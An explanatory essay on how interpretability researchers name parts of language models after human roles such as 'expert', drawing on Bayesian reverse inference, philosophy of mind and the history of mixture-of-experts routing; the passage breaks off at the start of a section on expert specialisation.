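# Role metaphors for parts of neural networks: experts, linguists and architects

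## Parts of a language model and the roles people give them

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often name a part after a human job or skill. The best-known example is the "expert", a sub-network found in many current large language models. Such a name is a role label, and the part it names is a component. A component is any part of a network that can be studied separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

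Role labels are convenient, but they carry assumptions. A human expert knows a subject, holds that knowledge personally and applies it with some judgement. Experiments are needed to show whether a component called an expert does any of these things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn against assuming that models which write like people also work like people. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

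### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the opening "A report about the Impressionists", where the next word should be "has" rather than "have" because the verb agrees with "report", not with the plural "Impressionists". It is a useful example to follow if we treat each word as a single token.

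The process starts with a table lookup. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the row for "Impressionists" becomes the starting state at that position. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Each component takes the current state as input and adds its own output to it, so that (leaving aside a rescaling step before each block) one layer of the network computes

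state after attention = state before + attention output

state after layer = state after attention + feed-forward output

and a large model repeats this over dozens of layers.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "Impressionists", a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one by comparing a vector derived from the current state (the query) with one derived from the state at each position (the key). The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of other vectors from those positions (the values), multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head puts most of its weight on "report", information about "report", including the fact that it is singular, can reach the position where the model has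 to predict a verb that agrees with it.

Even attention is described in human terms. Ferrando and colleagues write that each head "decides which positions to attend to", though the head compares vectors and then computes a weighted sum. In *Some intuitions about transformers*, Arora (2022) found that "attention", now the mechanism's name, appears only briefly in the 2014 translation paper by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced it, as an analogy in one paragraph.

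The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number (setting negative values to zero, for instance), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron usually means one entry in that longer list. Its incoming weights determine the pattern it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when active. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

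After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because every component has only added to the residual stream, the score for "has" is a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head directly raised the score for "has" relative to "have". This calculation leaves out the head's indirect effects, which may be large even when its direct contribution is almost zero, because later components depend on what it added.

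### Neurons, features and circuits

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what would justify saying that a neuron stands for the colour blue. The neuron should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its activity should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related things.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to humans. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026), an experiment on Qwen3.8-27B, reports that few neurons serve only one thing and that most contribute to many topics, patterns and languages.

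The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can store more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents one property of the input or output, and it can be a direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if feature A activates the first neuron, feature B activates the second, and feature C activates both equally. The three patterns are distinct, but each neuron responds to two features. These patterns overlap heavily in two dimensions, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, so the interference between features can be small, particularly if only a few are active at a time.

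Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that such neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

In recent years, researchers looking for an alternative to neurons as the basic unit of a network have most often turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons, but the reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's prediction error rose to that of a model trained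 with a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text used to train it, which is a problem if the goal is to recover the network's own basic units.

Attention heads are also polysemantic, and some representations seem to extend over several layers, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units for dividing up a network. The interpretability company Goodfire has proposed dividing the parameters, the fixed numbers that training produces, instead of the network's activity. Other researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that account for the model's behaviour on some task, such as the heads and feed-forward blocks that together correctly predict "has" after "A report about the Impressionists".

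A role label implies that the part it names does only one thing, but a polysemantic head does several. Calling such a head "the agreement head" may be accurate for sentences about reports but wrong for most of what the head does.

### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Most claims about what a component does rest on one of three methods.

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from the network's internal states. For example, they might collect the states at the last noun of several thousand sentences like the one about the Impressionists and train the classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it to choose the verb.

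In ablation, researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and see what changes. If zeroing one head makes "have" more probable than "has", that head mattered for agreement in that sentence. It helps to compare the result with the effect of ablating random components. In the Qwen experiment, silencing the neurons tied to a topic left the model unable to identify the field a text belonged to, while silencing the same number of random neurons changed nothing.

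Activation patching uses two prompts. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a component's activity is copied from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", to see whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

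Evidence that a language model stores a concept in one part does not show that it stores the concept only there. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases where researchers had strong evidence of this kind but could still alter the model's knowledge of the concept by changing a different part.

### Experts, linguists and architects

"Expert" is a technical term for one of the parallel sub-networks that replace the single feed-forward block in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer. A small learned function, the router, picks a few experts for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which an expert is a feed-forward network with the same internal form as the block it replaces. This definition doesn't mention knowledge, so a sub-network is called an expert even before training, and regardless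 of what it later learns.

"Linguist" has no such standing. No published study seems to use the word for a component. It is shorthand for a family of claims that some part of a network handles language itself, as opposed to facts or reasoning, and these claims concern parts of very different sizes:

- *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) describes certain attention heads as responsible for particular grammatical phenomena.
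- *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching to pick out the 1% of neurons with the largest effect on judgements about hierarchical grammar.
- Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, re-examines a common description of whole layers, in which early layers process syntax, middle layers begin to parse meaning and late layers integrate information over longer stretches.

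"Architect" is also shorthand, in this case for claims that some part of a model plans or organises the output before the model produces it. Again, no study appears to call a component by that name. The word may also confuse readers, since a network's "architecture" is the design its human builders chose. Rhyme is the favourite test case, because the last word of a couplet has to fit a word from much earlier. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "latent planning" for planning that happens entirely in hidden activity, and traces one step of it in the model Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Earlier studies had looked for planning in networks trained to plan, for example on the puzzle game Sokoban. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues were the first to locate a planning circuit inside a pretrained language model, in 2025.

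Some researchers openly use a human role as an analogy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* compares the middle layers of a transformer to an assembly line of painters. Nain and Pickett (2024), in *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, explain that the input is the canvas. The researchers skipped layers, ran them in a different order or ran them in parallel, and found that performance on some kinds of problem held up fairly well. This use of a role is more modest than "expert" or "linguist" because it describes how layers relate to one another, without implying that any single layer knows a subject.

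### Describing a part and explaining it

A functional description covers what a component responds to or what it contributes to the output, but not how it does either. Most role labels shorten a functional description to a single word. Sharkey and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses that still need testing, and complain that the field has often mistaken them for conclusions. One of their examples is a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed people the texts that most strongly activated given directions inside the language model BERT. The meanings people found for the same direction differed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

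Mechanistic evidence shows the steps by which components produce a behaviour, and it comes mostly from interventions such as ablation and patching. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four current uses of the word "mechanistic". The broadest covers all interpretability research. The narrowest requires a causal account of what happens inside the network between input and output, which excludes studies that only correlate a component's activity with particular inputs and outputs.

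Their example of a mechanism, a type of attention head called the induction head, shows the difference. A model given the sequence ABABA should predict B.

One could describe the head's function by saying that, when text repeats itself, the head raises the score of whichever token came next the previous time. This description is informative and can be reached just by looking at what the head attends to and which tokens' scores it raises. Someone who looked no further could easily call the head a copyist.

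In the mechanistic account, a second head in an earlier layer adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the state at each B contains the equivalent of "the previous token was A". At the final A, the induction head's query matches the keys of positions with that information, so most of its attention weight falls on the earlier Bs. The induction head then adds information about B to the residual stream, which raises the score for B.

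This explanation leads to predictions that the functional description does not. Ablating the earlier head should leave an intact induction head without a target. Patching in the earlier head's output from a text where B followed some other letter should shift weight away from B. If these predictions failed, the explanation would be wrong, but the functional description could still be true. "Copyist" is also a poor name for a single head, since the copying depends on two.

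Some researchers apply a stricter standard and ask for the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that induction heads are only part of an explanation by that standard. A complete explanation would also have to show how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attention to the earlier tokens becomes a prediction of B.

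## How a role name becomes a claim about what a part knows

The name "copyist" implies that one attention head does work that takes two. Names taken from professions can mislead much more, because a profession involves training, a body of knowledge and responsibility for a field. The misunderstanding usually builds in small steps that each look reasonable.

Suppose a language model has an MoE layer with many experts, and a researcher records which tokens the router sends to expert 12. (Expert 12 is fictional, and so are all the figures for it below.)

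1. The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model. Expert 12 processes 80% of the tokens in medical passages and 20% of the tokens everywhere else.
2. She reads a few dozen of the medical passages, sees drug names, symptoms and anatomical terms, and notes that expert 12 "handles medical text".
3. The phrase is too long for a chart, so she writes "the medical expert" instead.
4. A reader who sees only the chart concludes that part of the model knows medicine.

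The only measurement here is a count of tokens. By the end, the reader may hold several beliefs that nobody has tested:

- Expert 12 contains medical knowledge. It might instead respond to word fragments from Latin and Greek, which are common in medical writing, and contribute nothing to a diagnosis.
- Its inputs form one coherent subject. The researcher read only medical passages, so she doesn't know what the other tokens have in common, if anything.
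- It does the medical work alone. In fact other experts, attention heads and other layers also contribute to the answer.
- It will do well on new cases, such as a disease that never came up in the sample. The count covers which tokens reached expert 12, not whether its output helped.
- It acts with a purpose. A cardiologist takes a case because it falls within her field, whereas expert 12 runs whenever the router gives it one of the highest scores.

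Grammar encourages the belief that a part has a purpose. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a verb like "says" casts its subject as an agent, so "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already presents the program as a speaker. "Handles" has a similar effect in the note about expert 12. It takes very little to make people see an agent. In the Heider-Simmel experiment, which Freire and colleagues also describe, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and interpreted the movement as pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

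### Names that assume the answer

Complaints about such names go back about fifty years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, easily remembered names that describe what the programmer hopes a piece of a program will do, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell quoted the central passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and the newsletter Desystemize later reprinted it.

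The same substitution works on sentences about components. "The medical expert recognised the patient's condition" sounds like something the researcher saw. When "sub-network 12" replaces "the medical expert", a reader wants to know how the researcher found that out.

"Expert" on its own is close to McDermott's original case, since designers give a sub-network that name before it has learned anything. The researcher chose "medical expert" only after looking at the network's activity, so she has evidence for some of what the name means, but the words also imply things she has no evidence for.

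Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in modern machine learning and called it "suggestive definitions". Researchers coin a technical term that also has an everyday meaning, "thus sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them". Their examples include names for tasks ("reading comprehension"), techniques ("curiosity", "fear") and parts of models ("thought vectors"). Once such a term has a technical meaning, they argue, every later paper has to confuse its readers, whether it uses the term or replaces it. "Expert" now has such a meaning, so using the word risks misleading non-specialists, while avoiding it will puzzle specialists.

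Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of a well-known paper that reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". They object that the classifier and the dermatologists were doing different tasks. A dermatologist has to treat patients in varied and changing circumstances, while the classifier had achieved low error only on test images drawn from the same source as its training images. The name "Expert 12" has even less support, because nobody has measured that part's performance at all.

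The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the term "suitcase word" for a word that packs several different meanings together, and "attention" was one of his examples. "Expert" can mean a sub-network in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a sub-network that gets an unusual share of some kind of text, or something that knows a subject. So two researchers could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it "has a medical expert".

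### Reasoning backwards from activity

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain scans. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack examined reverse inference, a kind of argument he thought nearly every brain-imaging paper used somewhere, including his own. Researchers see that brain area Z was active during their task. Because Z was active in earlier studies when people were engaged in mental process X, they conclude that the people in their own study were engaged in X.

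One study he cites compared rats' brain activity when they suckled pups and when they received cocaine. The striatum, which researchers link with reward, was more active during suckling, and the study concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. This would follow only if nothing but reward activated the striatum.

Poldrack didn't think such arguments were worthless. He used Bayes' rule to work out how much they are worth:

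P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X | Z) is the probability that process X is going on, given that area Z is active. P(X) is the probability we would have given X before looking at the scan. The other terms are the probabilities that Z is active when X is going on and when it isn't. If many other processes also activate Z, the last product is large and we learn little about X from seeing Z active.

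He tried this on Broca's area, the textbook example of a language region, using a database of published brain-imaging comparisons. A cube of tissue at that location was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). So more than half of the comparisons that activated the area did not involve language. Someone who initially gave language processing a 50% chance would raise that to 69% after seeing the area active. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention.

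We can do the same calculation for expert 12, which runs on 80% of medical tokens and 20% of others. We'll assume that 5% of all tokens are medical.

P(medical | expert 12 runs) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

For example, 5,000 of 100,000 tokens might be medical. If expert 12, the "medical expert", processes 4,000 of those and 19,000 of the other 95,000, only about 17% of the 23,000 tokens it processes are medical.

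The researcher's count was correct. Most medical tokens do go to expert 12, but most of expert 12's tokens are not medical, and "handles medical text" blurs the two. Her choice of text matters as well. Here is the same expert, with the same 80% and 20%, on three collections of text:

| Share of all tokens that are medical | Share of expert 12's tokens that are medical |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
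| 50% | 80% |

A researcher who builds a test set that is half medical and half non-medical will find that four fifths of the tokens expert 12 processes are medical. She could publish that figure in good faith, but it would be far too high for the text the model normally processes. In ordinary text, most of expert 12's tokens would be medical only if it processed fewer than about 4% of the non-medical tokens.

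The specialisation may still be real. Expert 12 is four times as likely to run on a medical token as on any other, a bigger ratio than Poldrack found for Broca's area and language. But the ratio doesn't show which kind of token the expert processes most often. Nor does it show that medical knowledge is involved, because the word "the" in a cardiology paper also counts as a medical token.

Researchers who study neural networks have less excuse for guessing than neuroscientists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that these researchers can take exact measurements, repeat experiments perfectly and intervene anywhere in the network. For example, researchers can count how often expert 12 runs on legal text instead of estimating it from old studies.

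Better counting won't fix poorly chosen categories. Poldrack's database sorted cognition under headings such as memory, attention, music and reasoning, and he doubted that headings this coarse match the way the mind is organised. "Medical" is a similarly coarse heading, useful for arranging a library, but nothing in training requires a network to divide text that way.

Poldrack also found that smaller regions gave stronger evidence. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide raised the odds of language processing by a factor of 4.5, while activity in one 40 mm wide raised them by only 1.7. By analogy, we should be more suspicious of a role label for a whole layer than of one for a small component. But in language models, even a small component's label may be unreliable, because many single neurons are polysemantic.

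### Can a part know anything?

Even if every token sent to expert 12 were medical, some philosophers would object to saying that the expert knows medicine. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse their colleagues of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) defines this as ascribing to a part something that makes sense only when said of the whole. For example, an aeroplane flies, but its engines don't. Flight is mechanical, so the objection doesn't depend on minds being mysterious.

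Bennett and Hacker see knowledge as a set of abilities. An animal that knows something can act and respond in ways that it couldn't if it were ignorant, and it shows its knowledge by doing so. These abilities require the right structures in the brain, but they belong to the animal. Bennett and Hacker also deny that the brain contains information the way a book does. They point out that we can work out dates from a tree's rings, but this doesn't show that anything has encoded dates in the tree.

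A person can tell a tree's age by counting its rings, even though the tree doesn't know its age. Similarly, if a probing classifier can read the right diagnosis from expert 12's output, that output contains information about the diagnosis, but it doesn't follow that the expert knows the diagnosis.

In a language model, expert 12 receives a list of numbers and returns another. If knowing medicine means being able to answer medical questions, only the whole model could know medicine, because expert 12 can't answer them by itself. Bennett and Hacker would reject even that, because they hold that computers don't literally remember or calculate, let alone know anything. They consider it a mistake to ascribe psychological properties to a computer, but not a mereological mistake. The point about parts doesn't depend on their view of computers. Someone who says that a language model knows medicine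 would still need a separate argument to say that expert 12 does.

Bennett and Hacker allow exceptions. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, lists four ways to avoid the charge: using a word in a derivative sense, extending its normal use by analogy, using it as a homonym, or using it figuratively. "Expert" as the technical term for a sub-network could pass as a homonym, like "mouse" for the computer device. A writer commits the fallacy only by drawing conclusions that would follow from the word's ordinary meaning.

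### Dennett's defence of little agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Bennett and Hacker had criticised, thought the practice was fine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his 2007 reply, in which he calls it a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions". He argued that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words. In his view, part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, without full-blown belief, much as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

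Bennett and Hacker disagreed. They wrote that brains sort of believe things only in the sense that they are sort of oceans, since they have waves. The child can say "Daddy is a doctor" and can point at him when someone asks where the doctor is. They argued that part of a brain can't assert, answer or point, so it meets none of the criteria for even a rudimentary belief.

The joke doesn't answer Dennett's main argument, that this way of talking helps to explain things. In *Competition in the brain* (2008) he quotes his 1978 description of how an AI programmer would build a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, or little man, and the usual objection is that a little man who understands English needs another little man inside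 him to explain how he does it. Dennett's answer was that each homunculus has to be less clever than the one it helps to explain. The programmer keeps splitting the agents into stupider ones until a machine can replace them, because all they do is add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers.

Psychologists have used this strategy with some success. The Encyclopedia describes Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory, in which one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another works on visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" coordinates them. The sound component divides further into a store and a rehearsal loop. "Executive" is a role label, like "expert", but each component does less than the person whose memory it helps to explain.

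Dennett's rule is a useful test for role labels because it rules out those that repeat the ability they are meant to explain. "Medical expert" fails because it explains how a model answers medical questions by saying that part of the model knows medicine. A better label would be "expert 12 raises the scores of antibiotic names when the residual stream carries information about an infection". That job is much simpler than answering medical questions, so the label passes, and a researcher could then look for the weights that do it.

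Dennett's programmer wrote the flow chart, so "rememberer" was a job specification. In a trained network, however, Kästner and Crook observe in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that components take on specialised roles that the programmers usually don't anticipate. A researcher has to discover the division of labour, and it may not resemble an office. Dennett came to regret comparing the mind to a committee of homunculi. "Committee" suggested an efficient bureaucracy with clear reporting lines, which was reasonable for the software of the time, but he later thought that neurons compete with one another for influence.

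Even a wrong metaphor can be worth having if it leads to an experiment. Poldrack defends reverse inference as a way of finding hypotheses, and in a 2008 article he says that it will be most useful for driving further studies. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize suggestive language but don't want to ban it. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method, for keeping its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section marked "Motivation". The picture of transformer layers as painters on an assembly line gave researchers a reason to skip and reorder layers. "Medical expert" would also be fine as a source of hypotheses, since it suggests testing the model on medical questions with expert 12 switched off, which researchers can do without first believing that the name is accurate.

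### Functional analysis and mechanisms

Philosophers of science have two well-developed accounts of what it means to explain a system by its parts, and a role label has to meet different requirements under each.

Robert Cummins set out the first in a 1975 paper called *Functional Analysis*. To explain a capacity of a whole system, we divide it into other capacities and show how exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. For example, a factory can make a car because each station on the assembly line does one small job and the jobs come in a suitable order. Balderas Rosas cites Cummins among the sources for the requirement that the smaller functions be simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind. On this account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system, so it depends on which capacity we are trying to explain. The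 heart's function in circulation is to pump blood, but if we are explaining how a doctor can check a pulse by ear, the noise it makes matters too.

To satisfy Cummins, the researcher would have to say which ability of the model she is explaining, what simpler ability expert 12 contributes, and how that contribution combines with the others. She would not have to show that this simpler ability is located in a particular part of the network. As the Encyclopedia notes, cognitive subsystems are defined by what they do and need not match a particular piece of the brain. A model could answer a question about a drug by recognising the name, retrieving the side effects and choosing the wording, even if no single expert or attention head is responsible for any of these steps.

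Carl Craver's account of mechanisms, developed largly for neuroscience, requires real parts. An explanation has to identify the components, what each does and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to work this way, and they describe some of the activities involved. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns a sub-function to a part, and recomposition builds the system back up from what researchers have learned. A role label is a localisation claim, often made without decomposing the behaviour or recomposing the system.

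Craver also offers a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. Changing the part should change the behaviour, and triggering the behaviour should change what the part does. The researcher's count for expert 12 covers only the second half of this test. It shows that expert 12 runs more often when the model is given medical text, but not that the model's medical answers would be worse without expert 12.

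CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, shows why the extra work is worthwhile. Researchers fooled it by sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, which CLIP then classified as a phone. Kästner and Crook report that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Researchers found the explanation by looking inside the model, where some neurons respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Someone who tested such a neuron only on photographs could easily have named it an object recogniser, and that name would not have suggested that a written label could fool the model.

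Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between behaviourally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful ones, whose intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose one researcher thinks that expert 12 detects descriptions of disease, and another thinks it detects Latin and Greek word fragments. On medical journals, the two might make almost identical predictions. Both would expect the expert to respond to "myocardial infarction", but only the first would expect it to respond to "heart attack", and only the second would expect it to respond to a list of plant names in botanical Latin.

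Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini have argued that the two accounts are closer than they look, because a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the parts missing. It seems fair to treat the better role labels as such sketches. "Detector of Latin word fragments" names a simple job that could contribute to reading medical text, so it could be part of a functional analysis, and a researcher could test whether expert 12 does that job and whether the model's answers depend on it. "Medical expert" is not yet a sketch of a mechanism, because it doesn't describe what the sub-network does to the numbers it receives.

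## Why "experts" are called experts, and how the router chooses them

The word "expert" fitted the systems it came from better than it fits today's language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues described a way to divide a task among several small networks. They put "expert" in quotation marks when they introduced the term, and traced the idea to a presentation that Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton gave at a 1988 summer school.

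"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" describes a system designed to reduce interference. When a single network learns several subtasks, changing its weights to improve on one can make it worse at another. The system has several expert networks and a gating network, which receives the input and assigns each expert a proportion. After a wrong answer, training mainly changes the experts with large proportions for that case. The experts are "local" because changing one doesn't change the others' weights, and because each usually ends up handling a small region of the possible inputs.

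How the experts divide the work depends on the error that training minimises. Earlier systems compared the correct answer d with a blend of the experts' outputs o_i, weighted by the gate's proportions p_i:

error = ‖d − Σ p_i o_i‖²

Each expert then learns to correct whatever the others get wrong, so many of them contribute to every case. Jacobs and colleagues moved the sum outside:

error = Σ p_i ‖d − o_i‖²

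Now each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert that does better than the weighted average on a case gets a larger share of it, and one that does worse gets a smaller share. (Their experiments used a variant of this formula that learned faster.)

"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on recordings of 75 people saying four vowels. Each expert could only draw a straight line between two groups of sounds. In one run, an expert learned to separate the vowels of "heed" and "hid", while two others handled "had" and "hod". The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, and reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. Each mixture had four or eight experts, but in every run the router ended up giving practically zero weight to all but two or three of them.

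In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, a companion study with ten vowels, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) gave the gate each speaker's identity. The experts then divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. When the gate received only sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position instead. "Expert" is a reasonable name for these networks, since each gave complete answers for a recognisable group of cases. But researchers were also already describing the division geometrically. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs (1991) built a system that splits the space of inputs into nested regions.

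### From whole model to layer

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the modern version in 2017 in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placing a mixture of experts between two other layers of a language model. Most earlier mixtures were complete models, though Eigen and colleagues had used them as parts of a deeper network in 2013.

The purpose of using experts had also changed. More parameters let a network absorb more information, but in an ordinary network every parameter adds computation for every input. Shazeer and colleagues wanted the extra parameters without most of the extra computation. One of their models had 4,096 experts but used only four for each word. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of ordinary models needing about the same computation. Their largest layer had 131,072 experts.

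Current models still use experts for this purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to the specifications in *deepseek v4 pro*, an MoE layer in this model has 384 experts and runs six of them for each token, plus one that always runs.

| | 1991 | 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture is | the whole model | one layer | a layer, repeated through the model |
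| Experts | 4 or 8 | up to 131,072 | 384 per layer, plus 1 always on |
| Experts used | usually one per case | 4 per word | 6 per token, plus 1 always on |
| An expert outputs | a complete answer | numbers for the next layer | numbers for the next layer |
| Main reason for having experts | less interference | more parameters for the same computation | more parameters for the same computation |

Expert numbering restarts in each layer. The open model OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so it has 16 different experts numbered 12, with no particular connection between them.

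### One routing decision

The router holds one row of learned numbers for each expert. These rows form a matrix W. If h is the token's current state, the layer computes

scores = W h

output = Σ g_i E_i(h), summed over the chosen experts only

where E_i(h) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. In a common version, the router keeps the highest scores and turns them into weights with the softmax function.

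In this example, a layer has four experts, two of which run for each token. We use a state of two numbers, h = (3, 1), although real states contain thousands.

| Expert | Router's row | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.7) | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | does not run |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | does not run |

The score for expert 1 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.0, and the others work the same way. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so they run. Suppose that expert 1 outputs (1, −2) and expert 2 outputs (3, 2). The layer's output is

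0.73 × (1, −2) + 0.27 × (3, 2) ≈ (1.54, −0.92)

and the model adds this to the residual stream.

The router chooses before any expert has run, so it can't compare their answers. Training does give it some indirect information about which experts are useful, because it adjusts the router and the experts together and strengthens choices that lowered the prediction error. The output is also a blend, like the one Jacobs and colleagues had moved away from, so Experts 1 and 2 can learn to correct each other and neither needs to be right on its own.

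### Load balancing and shared experts

Idle experts did no harm in a vowel classifier, but in a large model they waste memory and hardware. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Experts that run more often learn faster, which makes the router choose them even more. When they trained a 256-expert model without correction, its busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load. Adding two balancing terms cut this to 1.14 times, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

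The usual remedy is still an extra term in the training loss. A common form is

balancing loss = N × Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of all assignments that went to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gave it. With four equally busy experts, every f and P is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If experts 1 and 2 took every token, with average probabilities of 0.4 each, the loss would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.6. Training would then push their probabilities down.

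The formula contains only shares and probabilities, so it doesn't encourage experts to specialize by subject, and a router that distributed tokens at random could satisfy it perfectly. Balancing the load can even prevent an expert from concentrating on one subject. In OLMoE, eight of the 64 experts in a layer run for each token, so an expert with an average load processes 12.5% of all tokens. If 5% of tokens are medical, then even an expert that received every one of them would spend at least 60% of its work on other text. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, the average load is under 1.6%, so an expert could process nothing but medical tokens without upsetting the balance.

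Some models balance the load without a loss term. They add a small bias to each expert's score when choosing, raising it for experts that receive too few tokens and lowering it for those that receive too many.

The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro use hash routing, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation also describes. A fixed rule, rather than a learned one, assigns each token to experts by its identity in the vocabulary, so each expert receives a more or less arbitrary collection of words and word fragments.

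The name "expert" is even odder for a shared expert, which processes every token. The layer adds its output to those of the chosen experts. Designers include shared experts to handle processing that most tokens need, so that the other experts don't all have to learn it separately. The proportion of medical tokens a shared expert receives, for example, is the same as in the whole text, so counting its tokens by topic can't show that it specialises in anything.

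### Similar states, similar experts

These design choices don't require experts to specialize by subject, but they might still lead to it. Developers of several MoE models have reported that text from different fields activates noticeably different experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) asked what causes these patterns and whether people can make sense of them.

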